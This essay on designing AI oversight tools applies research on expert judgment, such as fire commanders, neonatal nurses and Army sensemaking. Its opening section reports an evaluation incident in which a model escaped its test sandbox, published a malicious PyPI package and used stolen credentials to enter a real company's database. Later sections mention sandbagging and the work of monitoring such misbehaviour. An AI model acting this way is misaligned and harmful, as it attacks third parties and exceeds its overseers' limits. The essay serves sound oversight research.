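# Designing AI oversight tools around how experts make judgments under uncertainty

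## What overseers of AI models judge, and how expert judgment has been studied

Oversight of an AI model means judging whether the model's behaviour is acceptable and intervening when it is not. An overseer is a person who makes that judgment, or an AI agent acting on a person's behalf. Overseers usually judge from a partial record of the model's work rather than by watching it live. The record includes the model's answers, transcripts of its tool use, its written reasoning and, in some research settings, measurements of its internal activity. An oversight tool is software that selects, displays or explains this record for overseers. Psychologists have long studied how clinicians, nurses, fire commanders and others judge from incomplete evidence, and the findings of this research bear on how oversight tools should work.

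In July 2026, staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to judge a transcript from a cybersecurity test. In this capture-the-flag exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Over almost 1,900 actions, the model reached the internet, looked for an email account it could register with, and published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step it wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would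 be an attack and not okay, concluded that the internet was probably simulated, and carried on.

A reviewer could call this cheating, since the model went far outside its exercise. It could also be a misunderstanding, because the instructions were false. Or perhaps the model did nothing wrong, since it attacked as instructed.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concluded that the cause was something close to a misunderstanding. The company described this run and two other incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment (the harness is the software that runs a model in a test), though it added that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went fell short of ideal behaviour. The reviewers worked fast, starting on 23 July, finding all three incidents by the next day, and publishing on 30 July. In September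 Anthropic revised its verdict, saying that the model had read the evidence with a bias towards continuing and had pursued its task recklessly. The company also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

The new evidence came from experiments on the same transcript. Investigators showed each tool output by itself to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. In its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly done so for about 1%. The investigators also reran the model from chosen points after editing what it saw. Stronger signs of a real network made the model more likely to write that the target might be real, but had little effect on what it did. Only a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by its original route.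 The investigators found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, so "cheated" is still too strong a word for their results.

### Three oversight tasks

Reviewing outputs during use is the most familiar kind of oversight. A radiologist checks what an AI tool has marked on a scan, or a teacher checks the grades a model has given. The overseer has seconds or minutes for each item, and sees both the output and the case itself. They could usually do the task unaided, so they can compare the output with their own judgment. They sometimes learn whether the output was right, for instance when a patient's illness develops or a student appeals, but this tends to happen late and for only some cases.

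Auditing a model before release takes days or weeks, and the release date limits how long auditors have. The evidence is mostly transcripts, more than anyone can read. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an analysis of 6,390 transcripts from a testing programme in which many run to dozens of pages. After the July incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first automated pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A human auditor therefore reads only what earlier filters have let through, and filters miss things. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had overlooked a set that contained a fourth incident.

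Auditors seldom learn whether they were right unless a failure occurs later. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The shortage of known answers led the evaluation organisation METR to build a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, 2,690 of which people reviewed by hand. In one example from METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), an agent abandons a machine-learning task with about half its budget unused, although other models and humans had shown that the task was feasible. This might be sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but METR cautions that models can act this way for benign reasons. When nobody prompted the misbehaviour, the label is a reviewer's judgment. METR is more certain about another 1,505 runs because it instructed the model to misbehave in them, but it acknowledges that these examples are often obvious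 and may be unrealistic.

Interpreting a model's internals is research that can take months. The overseer uses an interpretability tool, which reports on a model's internal workings or on what drove its output. Usually no independent record exists of what an internal state represents, so the researcher may never find out whether an interpretation was correct. Anthropic's investigators used one tool that turns internal activity into paragraphs of ordinary language, and warned that these paragraphs can contain invented claims. They put the most trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting these. That is a weak reason, since both methods depend on the model giving an honest and accurate account of itself, and the July verdict had relied on such an account.

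### What overseers need from an interface

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a search for cues, the observable signs from which an overseer infers what is going on. The overseer accumulates cues until they justify intervening. The cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. Each of these conditions needs different support from an interface. Logs and uncertainty estimates make cues available, and alerts and a clear layout help people notice them. Interpretation depends on agreed standards for what counts as a problem, explanations of why a cue matters, and feedback about past judgments.

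Applied to the Mythos 5 transcript, the scheme places the difficulty fairly clearly in interpretation. The July reviewers had noticed the telling cues. In their report, they quoted the model's remark that publishing the package would be "NOT okay", and observed that a human participant would probably have realised this was no longer just an exercise. By September, the interpretation of those cues had changed. Showing the reviewers more of the transcript would have helped them little, but a quick way to rerun the model with altered evidence might have helped a good deal.

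Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers monitor a system's aggregate behaviour, and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. A radiologist who corrects one report may have found a fault that only a developer can fix, so the interface needs a way to pass the case on. The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar. Its proponents tried it by filling in a template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring case exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The exercise was a useful test of the template as a planning aid, but it does not show that overseers who work under the framework catch more errors.

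In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) observed twelve people with grading experience in computer science or psychology as they oversaw an AI model's grading. Participants received 82 student answers, the AI's marks and a sample solution, and had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most started by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's mark. They later called this inefficient, and some felt frustrated, bored or useless. One participant knew that the job was to oversee the AI but said that, because the answers were laid out like an exam, "I reverted to old habits".

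The researchers identified four needs from the discussions. Overseers want to understand their role, to know what the AI is good at and how it reaches its decisions, to contribute something that matters, and to have contact with other overseers and with the AI. The researchers combined these needs with a theory of work design to produce twelve considerations for interface designers. In the participants' paper prototypes, two groups left out the accept/reject choice on individual answers because it encouraged them to go through every answer, and one of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers so they could concentrate on a subset.

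The study is small, and its participants were between 20 and 32 years old. It records what they experienced and wanted but does not count the errors they caught. Some of their wishes could make oversight worse. One participant proposed starting with the marks the AI was least confident about, which would leave its confident mistakes until last. Another group gave the AI a human-like name and appearance, and Faas and colleagues warn that such designs risk bias and over-reliance.

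### What the EU AI Act asks

Both law and psychology call this kind of over-reliance automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without the checking one would otherwise have done. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes an older definition, in which people use the automated result "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

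The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables human overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, "to remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically, to interpret the output correctly, to disregard or reverse it, and to stop the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must also verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. The article covers systems "during the period in which they are in use", so it applies to the review of outputs, not to pre-release audits or interpretability research.

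Requiring overseers to be aware of automation bias is a modest demand. According to Sterz and colleagues, an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to stay attentive) and the intention to do the job properly. Awareness of automation bias supplies only a little of that knowledge. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Enforcement is also uncertain. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address.

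Providers have some time to work this out because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The annotated *Article 14* at artificialintelligenceact.eu says the article now applies from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems in the Act's Annex III, which include AI used in education and employment. Under the same schedule, it applies from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which covers AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

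### Two ways of studying expert judgment

Naturalistic decision making is the study of how experienced people make decisions in real work, under time pressure, uncertainty and high stakes. Several researchers began this work independently in the 1980s, and a US Army research programme under Judith Orasanu funded some of them and brought them together. About 30 researchers met in 1989 and coined the field's name, as Klein and Wright recount in *Macrocognition* (2016). The field's main method is cognitive task analysis, a family of semi-structured interviews. People cannot reliably explain why they decided as they did, so the interviewer takes an expert back through a particular incident and asks what they noticed and what else was going on. The researcher then infers how the expert reached the judgment. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), give the example of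 neonatal nurses who could tell that an infant was developing an infection but at first could not say how. Interviews about specific cases revealed the cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

Researchers in the heuristics and biases tradition test judgments against a norm, such as a statistical rule or a known outcome, mostly in laboratory experiments. Kahneman and Klein trace the tradition's sceptical attitude to a 1954 monograph by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies and found that simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes better than human judges, most of them clinical psychologists, in almost every case, even though the formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had. A 1970 study by Goldberg helps explain why. He asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality-test profiles, fitted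 a formula to each clinician's judgments, and then tested both on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were fitted to. A formula can outperform the clinician it imitates if the clinician is inconsistent, and clinicians who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions.

The traditions also measure expertise differently. Naturalistic researchers compare a professional with the best people in the profession, usually as identified by colleagues. Researchers on heuristics and biases compare the same professional with the best possible use of the available information, which is a harder test. An experienced clinician can pass the first test but fail the second if they outperform novices but are less accurate than a formula. Both standards are hard to apply to people who read AI transcripts, because few reviewers have a record of confirmed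 successes and few naturally occurring transcripts come with a known answer.

These starting points lead to different remedies for the same mistake. Klein and Wright describe a series of railway accidents in which locomotive engineers failed to stop at danger signals. The obvious diagnosis was inattention, and the response included a campaign called "Keep the Focus". Researchers who interviewed the engineers and observed them at work found that every signal included a red light that was always on, so they learned nothing from seeing it. Crowded track layouts also made it hard to see which signal belonged to which line. The campaign resembles Article 14's demand for awareness, whereas the field study found problems with the equipment. An oversight tool that puts a warning on every transcript would have the same defect as the red light.

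Naturalistic research therefore tends to produce tools that build on experts' existing skills, through displays that highlight the cues experts use and training that teaches those cues to others. In ShadowBox, a training method that Klein and Wright describe, a trainee works through a scenario, ranks the options at each decision point and writes down the reasons. The trainee then sees how a panel of experts ranked the same options, and why. A version for AI auditors could stop the Mythos 5 transcript at the remark about the real internet and have trainees decide what to check next. It would need a panel whose judgment was worth copying. Whether transcript reviewers can develop such judgment depends on conditions that the work on nurses and fire commanders helped to identify.

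Researchers who study heuristics and biases favour formulas, fixed rubrics and compulsory second looks, which restrict informal judgment or replace it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a procedure of this type in which both overseers are AI models. One model judges transcripts against a written rubric that includes a "tough call" mark for doubtful cases. For each case flagged as severe, a second model writes the best argument that the misbehaviour did not occur, then decides whether the original ruling should stand. The search for contrary evidence is therefore routine, but only for findings of severe misbehaviour. The second model can remove false alarms, but it never sees a transcript that the first model excused, and the July reading of Mythos 5 erred on the side of excusing.

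## Fire commanders and neonatal nurses: how recognition works and when to trust it

Rubrics and compulsory second looks take time, and an organisation needs them less where experienced people already judge well. The best-known account of how such people judge is *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988). It draws on interviews with 26 fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews and equipment at a fire. They had served for 23 years on average, and none for fewer than 12. They described 32 demanding incidents, 29 of them fires.

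Each interview lasted about two hours. The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then reconstructed the sequence of events and went back through it, asking what the officer had known at each point, what he was trying to achieve and what else he had considered. They counted 156 decision points, meaning points where an officer could have acted differently. Officers usually could not name an alternative, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, or suggested an option themselves.

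The commanders had made more than 80% of these decisions in under a minute. At over 80% of the decision points, they had recognised the situation as a familiar type and taken the action that went with it. They had weighed options against each other at fewer than 12%. The researchers had expected them to save time by comparing only two options, and had thought even this hypothesis radical. Many commanders did not feel that they had decided anything. The first fire chief Klein interviewed began by saying, "This is going to be a short interview. I don't make decisions," according to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*.

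One exception was a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for a week and drew in crews from six small towns, none of whom had fought anything like it. Their chiefs argued over what to do, achieved little for two days and spent the third day planning. "Our heads were like stone," one of them said. Consultants with experience of such fires immediately saw what was needed. The chiefs were senior officers, so the episode suggests that recognition depends on experience with the particular kind of problem, which rank or years of service cannot replace.

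### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and his colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these accounts. In this model, a person recognises a situation as familiar, the recognition suggests one action, and the person checks that action by imagining how it would go. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) describes four things that come with recognition: realistic goals, the cues that deserve attention, expectancies (beliefs about what should happen next), and a typical action.

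The commander checks the action through mental simulation, picturing it in this place, with these people and this equipment. If it seems to work, he goes ahead. If he sees a flaw, he modifies the action, and if he can't fix it, he rejects the action and turns to the next most typical one. He considers one option at a time and stops at the first that is good enough, a strategy the economist Herbert Simon named satisficing.

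In *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, Klein (1997) sets out the later form of the model's three variants. In the first, a simple match, the person recognises the situation and acts without any conscious check. In the second, the situation is unclear or something violates an expectancy, so the person has to diagnose it first, often by building a story that accounts for the evidence. If there are rival explanations, they may build a story for each and judge which is more plausible. In the third, the situation is clear but the person needs to simulate the action mentally. The model therefore includes comparison between explanations of what is happening. People who read AI transcripts spend most of their time on this kind of diagnosis.

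A fire in a four-storey apartment building shows the steps. The commander saw no smoke at the front, went round to the side and found flames climbing the laundry chute. He recognised a vertical-shaft fire that had just started. His goal was to put it out before it spread, and the cue that mattered was how far up the shaft it had reached. He expected his crews could get above it in time. The typical action is to attack such a fire from above, so he sent hoses to the first and second floors.

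The crews reported that the fire had already passed the second floor. The commander returned to the front and saw smoke coming from under the eaves. He pictured how the fire must have travelled, up the chute to the fourth floor and then along the corridor. He now recognised a different type of fire, one that put the whole building at risk. His new goal was to get people out, and the front stairway, which he had ignored until then, now mattered as the escape route. He expected the fire might spread too fast for a complete evacuation. He stopped the attack on the fire, ordered a search and called in a second crew. Everyone got out, although the fire gutted the building.

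The commander's new decision followed from a change in his understanding of the fire. He did not compare courses of action at either point. He gave up his first interpretation quickly, perhaps because it had led him to expect something definite, which the crews' report could contradict.

A violated expectancy can be useful even to someone who cannot explain it. In another incident, an officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water at what looked like the source of the fire. It had little effect, and the room became very hot and strangely quiet. He did not know what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues thought he had more likely noticed a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together.

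A rescue from a highway overpass shows the limits of mental simulation. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a sign. The commander first considered the standard harness, which fastens from the front, but saw that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. Fastening it from behind would have strained her back. He rejected the harness, then a rescue strap for similar reasons, and chose a ladder belt, all in less than a minute. The belt was made for firefighters in heavy coats, so the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have used a plain rope. It had not occurred to him because firefighters no longer regarded ropes as a main rescue tool.

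Klein and colleagues predicted that people under time pressure would ignore decision aids that offer them options, or perform worse with them, but would benefit from aids that help them understand the situation. The fireground study did not test this prediction, and *Decision Making in Action* gives reasons not to apply it everywhere. People are more likely to use analysis instead of recognition when their data are abstract text and numbers, or when they must justify the result. Both are usually true of AI audits. Recognition can also lead to "tunnel vision and self-deception" when the task is to anticipate the worst thing an enemy might do, and an auditor looking for hidden misbehaviour has a similar task.

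### How interviews recovered the nurses' cues

Neonatal nurses have more time than fire commanders, but their cues are fainter. Kahneman and Klein give the example of nurses interviewed by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, who recognised life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. A few of the cues that emerged from the interviews were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so general medical knowledge could have misled a newcomer. Crandall and another colleague then confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and turned them into a training programme.

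*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) used the same interview method to study a different disease, necrotizing enterocolitis. This bowel infection mostly affects infants with a low birth weight and kills 20% to 40% of those who develop it. Its early signs are easy to mistake for an immature digestive system. Militello interviewed 14 experienced nurses, whom managers had nominated as experts in assessing patients, and five nurses with one to three years in neonatal intensive care.

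Each nurse recalled a case in which they had correctly suspected the disease. The nurse and interviewer drew up a timeline together and marked each point where the nurse's assessment had changed. The interviewer then asked what the nurse had been thinking at different points. Nurses also described a false alarm, and a case they had missed or mistaken for something else. Recalling a specific case is a good way to recover cues that people cannot list on request, because a nurse who cannot define "looking ill" may still remember what changed between two visits to the cot. The interviews yielded 117 changes of assessment, and coders recorded the cues and the nurse's level of concern and actions for each.

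Nurses relied on combinations of cues, because single cues meant little. For example, they mentioned an increase in the baby's girth in 29% of assessments at the lowest level of concern and in 19% at the highest. One or two early digestive signs, such as a larger girth or hidden blood in the stool, made them watch more closely. If two or more of these appeared with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, they usually called a doctor or the nurse in charge. A late sign such as a hard abdomen made them call a doctor at once. Nursing textbooks often listed all these signs without separating early from late.

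Experienced nurses also judged each sign against that baby's history. When something looked out of range, they searched the chart for a harmless explanation as well as for further signs of trouble. They already looked for contrary evidence as part of their work, though no tool or procedure required it.

Militello suggested that electronic charts should follow the nurses' reasoning by plotting changes over time and highlighting unexpected values. She did not build such a chart or test whether the combinations of cues predict the disease in new cases. She was surprised to find few differences between the experienced and the newer nurses, and suggested that two years may be enough to learn the task. That is plausible, but with only five newer nurses the study could easily have missed a real difference. The managers' nominations may also have been a poor guide to skill.

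### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Kahneman and Klein adopt Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue gives the expert access to something stored in memory, and the memory provides the answer. An intuition therefore deserves trust only if the environment offers valid cues and the person has had enough opportunity to learn them.

Cue validity is how reliably a cue accompanies what a judge takes it to indicate. A burning building very probably gives some sign before it collapses, and an infant with an infection changes before the obvious symptoms appear. Public information about a company is much less useful for predicting its share price, because the price already reflects it. Cues also appear to be weak in long-term political forecasting, where Philip Tetlock found that highly educated, experienced experts did no better than untrained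 newspaper readers. Valid cues do not have to give certainty. Good poker players lose many hands, but they can still learn to recognise a favourable bet.

People need prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback to learn the cues. Chess masters need an estimated 10,000 hours, while a child learns to tell dogs from cats after far fewer than a thousand examples. Nobody can acquire the skill without encountering the relevant cases. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters whose experience of other fires had not prepared them for a skyscraper where the heat shielding of the structural supports was unexpectedly damaged.

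People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. In the early twentieth century, a physician often had intuitions about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and many of them fell ill because he had infected them. He had plenty of practice and clear feedback, and each new case made him more certain, but the outcomes depended on his own actions. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls such settings "wicked" environments. An AI auditor would be in a similar position if their verdicts became the labels used to score later verdicts.

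He probably felt as sure as the neonatal nurses did. Confidence is a poor guide because it depends largely on how well the information fits together, and much less on how good it is. Several weak signs that repeat one another make a coherent story, so people tend to believe it too strongly. Kahneman experienced this as a young man in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt he knew each candidate and could foresee how they would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing about their performance, yet he still felt the same way about the next candidate. Kahneman named this the illusion of validity.

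According to Kahneman and Klein, experts can be good at noticing when a situation does not fit a familiar pattern, as the officer above the basement fire did. They are much worse at telling whether their own judgment comes from skill or from a rule of thumb, because the two feel the same. This is a reason for an oversight tool to ask users which cue led to their verdict, and to rely less on how sure they say they are.

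Skill is also uneven within a single profession. James Shanteau's 1992 review found genuine expertise in some occupations, including livestock judges and test pilots, and poor performance by experienced people in others, including stockbrokers and court judges. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both groups. Auditors may be skilled with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much less skilled at detecting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness fractionated expertise and consider it normal.

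A likely cause is that different tasks in the same job come with different feedback. A psychotherapist may get good feedback on short-term judgments but late, sparse and ambiguous feedback on long-term failures. Confidence earned on the short-term task can then carry over to the long-term one. But engineers and weather forecasters typically refuse to judge matters outside their competence, which Kahneman and Klein attribute to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. It therefore makes more sense to assess a person's expertise separately for each kind of judgment than to ask whether they are an expert overall.

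### Objections to the evidence

The fireground study relied on officers' memories, and 11 of its 32 incidents were more than three years old. Even an officer who remembered an incident accurately might have compared two options in a split second without knowing it. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often lack access to the causes of their own judgments.

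Klein and colleagues replied that they had asked officers what they were seeing, hearing and thinking at a specific moment, not simply why they acted. They had also pressed for comparisons between options before accepting any other account, and the officers still insisted that they had made none. This is a good answer to the suspicion that officers said what the interviewers wanted to hear, but it does not rule out unconscious comparison. In *Decision Making in Action*, Klein concedes this and places the burden of proof on those who believe it happened. That is only half convincing, because his own claim that officers match situations to stored patterns also concerns a process nobody can observe. The 1988 report was more careful and presented the interviews as a source of hypotheses rather than firm evidence for the model.

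Later studies depended less on memory. In *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting*, Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990) studied the teams that command large forest fires, partly by observing a real fire with 4,000 crew members. Recognition accounted for 51% of 110 decision points and was more common in decisions about fighting the fire (56%) than in organisational ones, such as whether to relieve someone of command (39%). Klein also cites research that found officers on Aegis cruisers, the type of ship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, compared options less than 5% of the time.

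The proportion of decisions made by recognition depends partly on what researchers count. The original figure of 80% included trivial decisions. A second study of fire commanders, limited to non-routine command decisions, found that experts used recognition in 58% of their decisions and novices in 46%. The study covered only 81 decisions, so that gap could be due to chance. The proportion was 60% for experienced design engineers, who were under no time pressure, and 42% for tank platoon leaders in their first ten days of training. The evidence supports the claim that experienced people often decide without comparing options, but not that they nearly always do.

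These percentages don't measure whether the decisions were good. Klein and colleagues wrote that they were studying how commanders decided, not whether they were correct, and they found errors of judgment in some incidents. Naturalistic researchers also tend to let colleagues identify the experts, and colleagues may reward seniority or a confident manner. Kahneman and Klein answer that the consensus must reflect real success, as when firefighters agree that a blaze would have spread less under a different captain. They consider this enough to separate highly competent people from mediocre ones. It is probably enough to identify which cues are worth studying. To show that those cues lead to accurate judgments, researchers need outcomes that nobody's reputation can influence, such as the blood tests that later confirmed the nurses' suspicions.

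The most serious challenge comes from research on statistical prediction. Formulas have also beaten clinicians outside the early psychology research of Meehl and Goldberg. In 2000, Grove and colleagues analysed 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. The formula was more accurate in 63 of them, the clinicians were more accurate in eight, and there was no difference in 65. The tasks where the formula was clearly better included predicting suicide attempts and detecting throat infections.

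Kahneman and Klein reply that most of these tasks were noisy or very complex, so the available cues were weak. The formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the clinicians. Formulas do better in such conditions because they are consistent and because statistical analysis can find cues too weak for a person to notice. Kahneman and Klein know of no study in this tradition in which clinicians missed a highly valid cue that the formula used. They expect people with enough experience and good feedback to find strong cues themselves. Formulas also do better in highly predictable settings, because people's attention lapses.

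This reply persuasively explains why formulas win, but it is harder to use in advance. Kahneman and Klein infer that political forecasting lacks valid cues partly from experts' failure at it, so they cannot then use the lack of valid cues to excuse that failure. Cue validity needs an independent measure, and the accuracy of the best available formula is an obvious candidate. The throat infections are also a warning, because Kahneman and Klein class medicine as an environment of fairly high validity, yet the formula did better on this ordinary diagnosis.

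Formulas cannot replace judgment everywhere because they are hard to build. Their builders need to know which variables matter, have a measurable outcome and a body of similar cases, and expect conditions to stay stable. Lenders meet these requirements, and formulas have largely replaced loan officers, making decisions faster and fairer. A commander at an overpass does not meet them. The neonatal research falls somewhere in between. Interviews had to recover the nurses' cues before anyone could write them into a rule, but Militello's combinations already come close to one. Kahneman and Klein agree that people must keep supervising any formula that replaces judgment, in case conditions change, but add that automation bias makes this difficult.

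## Army officers reading conflicting reports: how an understanding forms and gets stuck

Recognition helps less when evidence arrives over weeks, in fragments that contradict one another. People then have to build an explanation and decide, as each report comes in, whether it still holds. Klein's company, Klein Associates, studied how they do this in a three-year project for the US Army that began in 2001. *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007) describes the resulting data/frame theory of sensemaking. Sensemaking is the deliberate effort to fit evidence to an explanation and an explanation to the evidence.

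The participants were information operations officers, who try to influence how people in a foreign country make decisions. Six experts and six novices read situation reports one at a time and said what they thought was going on. The researchers built three scenarios from real peacekeeping incidents in Bosnia, with 11 to 17 reports in each. Each scenario mixed reports from several storylines with messages that belonged to none of them.

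One scenario centered on a sewage problem at a refugee camp. Nobody fixed it, cholera broke out, and refugees who moved to a second camp took the disease with them. Other reports dealt with winter preparations and supply routes. An officer had to see that the sewage and the movement of refugees, which looked like separate administrative problems, were becoming a single emergency.

*Instructional Methods for Training Sensemaking Skills* (Phillips and Battaglia, 2003) reports that experts and novices reasoned in much the same way, although the researchers had expected the experts to reason in more complex ways. The researchers identified at least 14 types of causal inference in the officers' comments. Everyone tried to connect the messages, even the irrelevant ones, and the experts found more connections because they knew more.

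### Frames and anchors

A frame is the story, map or other explanation that organises the evidence and determines what counts as evidence. Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake*, an essay on the theory, quotes an example from a 2007 chapter by Klein and colleagues. During a desert exercise, a Marine sergeant saw an enemy tank take cover and reported it. A brigadier general saw the same tank, but his frame included the knowledge that tanks tend not to operate alone, so he checked the places where a second one would probably hide. He found it and kept looking until he had located a whole company and a camouflaged supply post.

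In the theory, one or two early pieces of data act as anchors that bring a frame to mind, and the person then uses the frame to search for more data. A frame rests on three or four anchors at most. In another of the chapter's examples, a staff officer, Captain B, was trying to understand why two Army helicopters had collided. At first he knew only that it had happened at night, so he suspected a problem with night-vision goggles. When he heard about bad weather, he thought the crews had flown into cloud. He then learned that they had been flying below the clouds, and that the rear helicopter had a load slung beneath it, which would have made it hard to slow down.

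This explanation was better, but Captain B couldn't see why the least agile aircraft had been at the back. He eventually found out that the wind had shifted and the formation had switched to an approach it had not rehearsed, with a U-turn before landing. The new approach had put the loaded helicopter in the rear.

The earlier a misleading anchor appears, the harder it is to recover from. The chapter cites Patterson and colleagues' 1998 study of intelligence analysts reviewing published articles. If the first articles were misleading, the analysts' later searches often continued in the same wrong direction. An oversight tool that opens a case with one flagged passage also supplies an anchor, whether or not its designers intended it to.

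Commoncog describes a remedy proposed by Klein and colleagues, in which software would record the anchors behind an analyst's current frame and the candidates the analyst had set aside, so that the analyst could return to them if the frame failed. The list would be short, so it would be easy to keep. Summarising the evidence is not a substitute for this record. Sieck and colleagues accept that tools which condense large amounts of data can reveal unnoticed patterns, but they point out that analysts still interpret the summary through their own frames.

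### Six activities on a bus route in Kosovo

The theory divides sensemaking into six activities: elaborating, questioning, preserving, comparing, seeking and replacing frames. They have no fixed order, and many episodes involve only some of them. A real incident that the researchers later turned into an experiment contains all six, though one appears only briefly.

In spring 2002, American peacekeepers in Kosovo were escorting a bus that took Serb students from their enclave to college, with one armoured vehicle ahead of it and another behind. A bomb had killed 17 people on a bus in 1999, but the escorts were expensive and the commander decided to withdraw them in stages. The core of his staff's frame was the assumption that students would decide for themselves whether to keep riding.

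The staff elaborated the frame, meaning they extended it with more detail. Since the students were the people to persuade, staff showed them video from surveillance drones and let them wave at the aircraft and see themselves on the monitors. Between 60 and 80 students were riding each day, but the number fell to between 50 and 60 after the first armoured vehicle left on 1 May. The staff had expected a small drop and assumed that riders would return, which was sensible at this stage. They were preserving the frame, meaning they kept it by finding a reason to discount data that didn't fit.

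On 15 May a lightly armed guard on the bus replaced the second vehicle, and the number of riders fell to ten. The staff began questioning the frame, meaning they noticed that the data no longer fit it. But the bus drivers were threatening to strike, while the students said only that they felt unsafe, so the staff concentrated on the drivers.

Comparing frames means holding two or more explanations and looking for evidence that distinguishes between them. The staff did this only briefly, when they ruled out bad weather and exams. The commander then asked, "What are we missing?" and sent his teams back to find out why the students felt unsafe. He was seeking a frame, which people do when the old explanation has failed and no good candidate has replaced it. The students now said their mothers would not let them go. The staff replaced the frame with one in which parents made the decision, and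 changed their plan, visiting about 80 homes to talk about security.

The mothers made the decision, but their reason seems to have been lack of security, as the students had said from the start. Sieck and colleagues instead treat the students' first answer as an excuse that hid the real one. But the number of riders rose only to between 20 and 30 a day after the home visits, and returned to normal the following year, when the peacekeepers added escorts and patrols at random times.

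The researchers believe the six activities cover all the sensemaking they saw in three years, but they revised the list while reading many of the same incidents, so this isn't an independent test. When they later tried to sort officers' comments by activity, they could distinguish only elaborating, questioning and comparing. In both groups, roughly 60% of the sensemaking comments elaborated a frame, about a third questioned it, and no more than 5% compared it with another.

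### What experience added

The experts in the Bosnia study questioned the quality of reports more often than the novices, who tended to take them at face value. The novices were also less sure which messages mattered and more likely to dismiss an important one as noise. They could spot several causes and effects but did not know how to link them. They treated the reports as a puzzle to solve, while the experts thought about what they could do with the information.

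These novices had served in the Army for 18 years on average, but had only about one year of experience in information operations, compared with about four for the experts. In the later experiments, several participants objected that their field was too new and complicated to have experts, though they could still say which colleagues were best.

The experts' advantage seems to come from specific knowledge. Phillips and Battaglia describe a separate study in which experienced tacticians coached ten Marine lieutenants through ambush scenarios. The lieutenants improved, but only highly specific knowledge about ambushes carried over between scenarios. The researchers saw no sign of a general sensemaking skill. This suggests training people who review AI transcripts with many worked cases rather than general advice on critical thinking.

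Sieck and colleagues later reanalysed comments from 11 of the officers. Experts used fewer hedges such as "maybe", and tended to work out what was happening before proposing any action. Neither difference was statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = .085 and .101), though the researchers list the second among their main findings. The test on hedging also treated each statement as independent, although all the statements came from the same 11 people.

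Two larger experiments used the same 60 people. Twenty were civilians with no military background, 23 had nearly finished their training in information operations, and 17 had field experience. Colleagues had named four of the 17 as experts. Each participant read a scenario, thought aloud about it, and said what else they would want to know.

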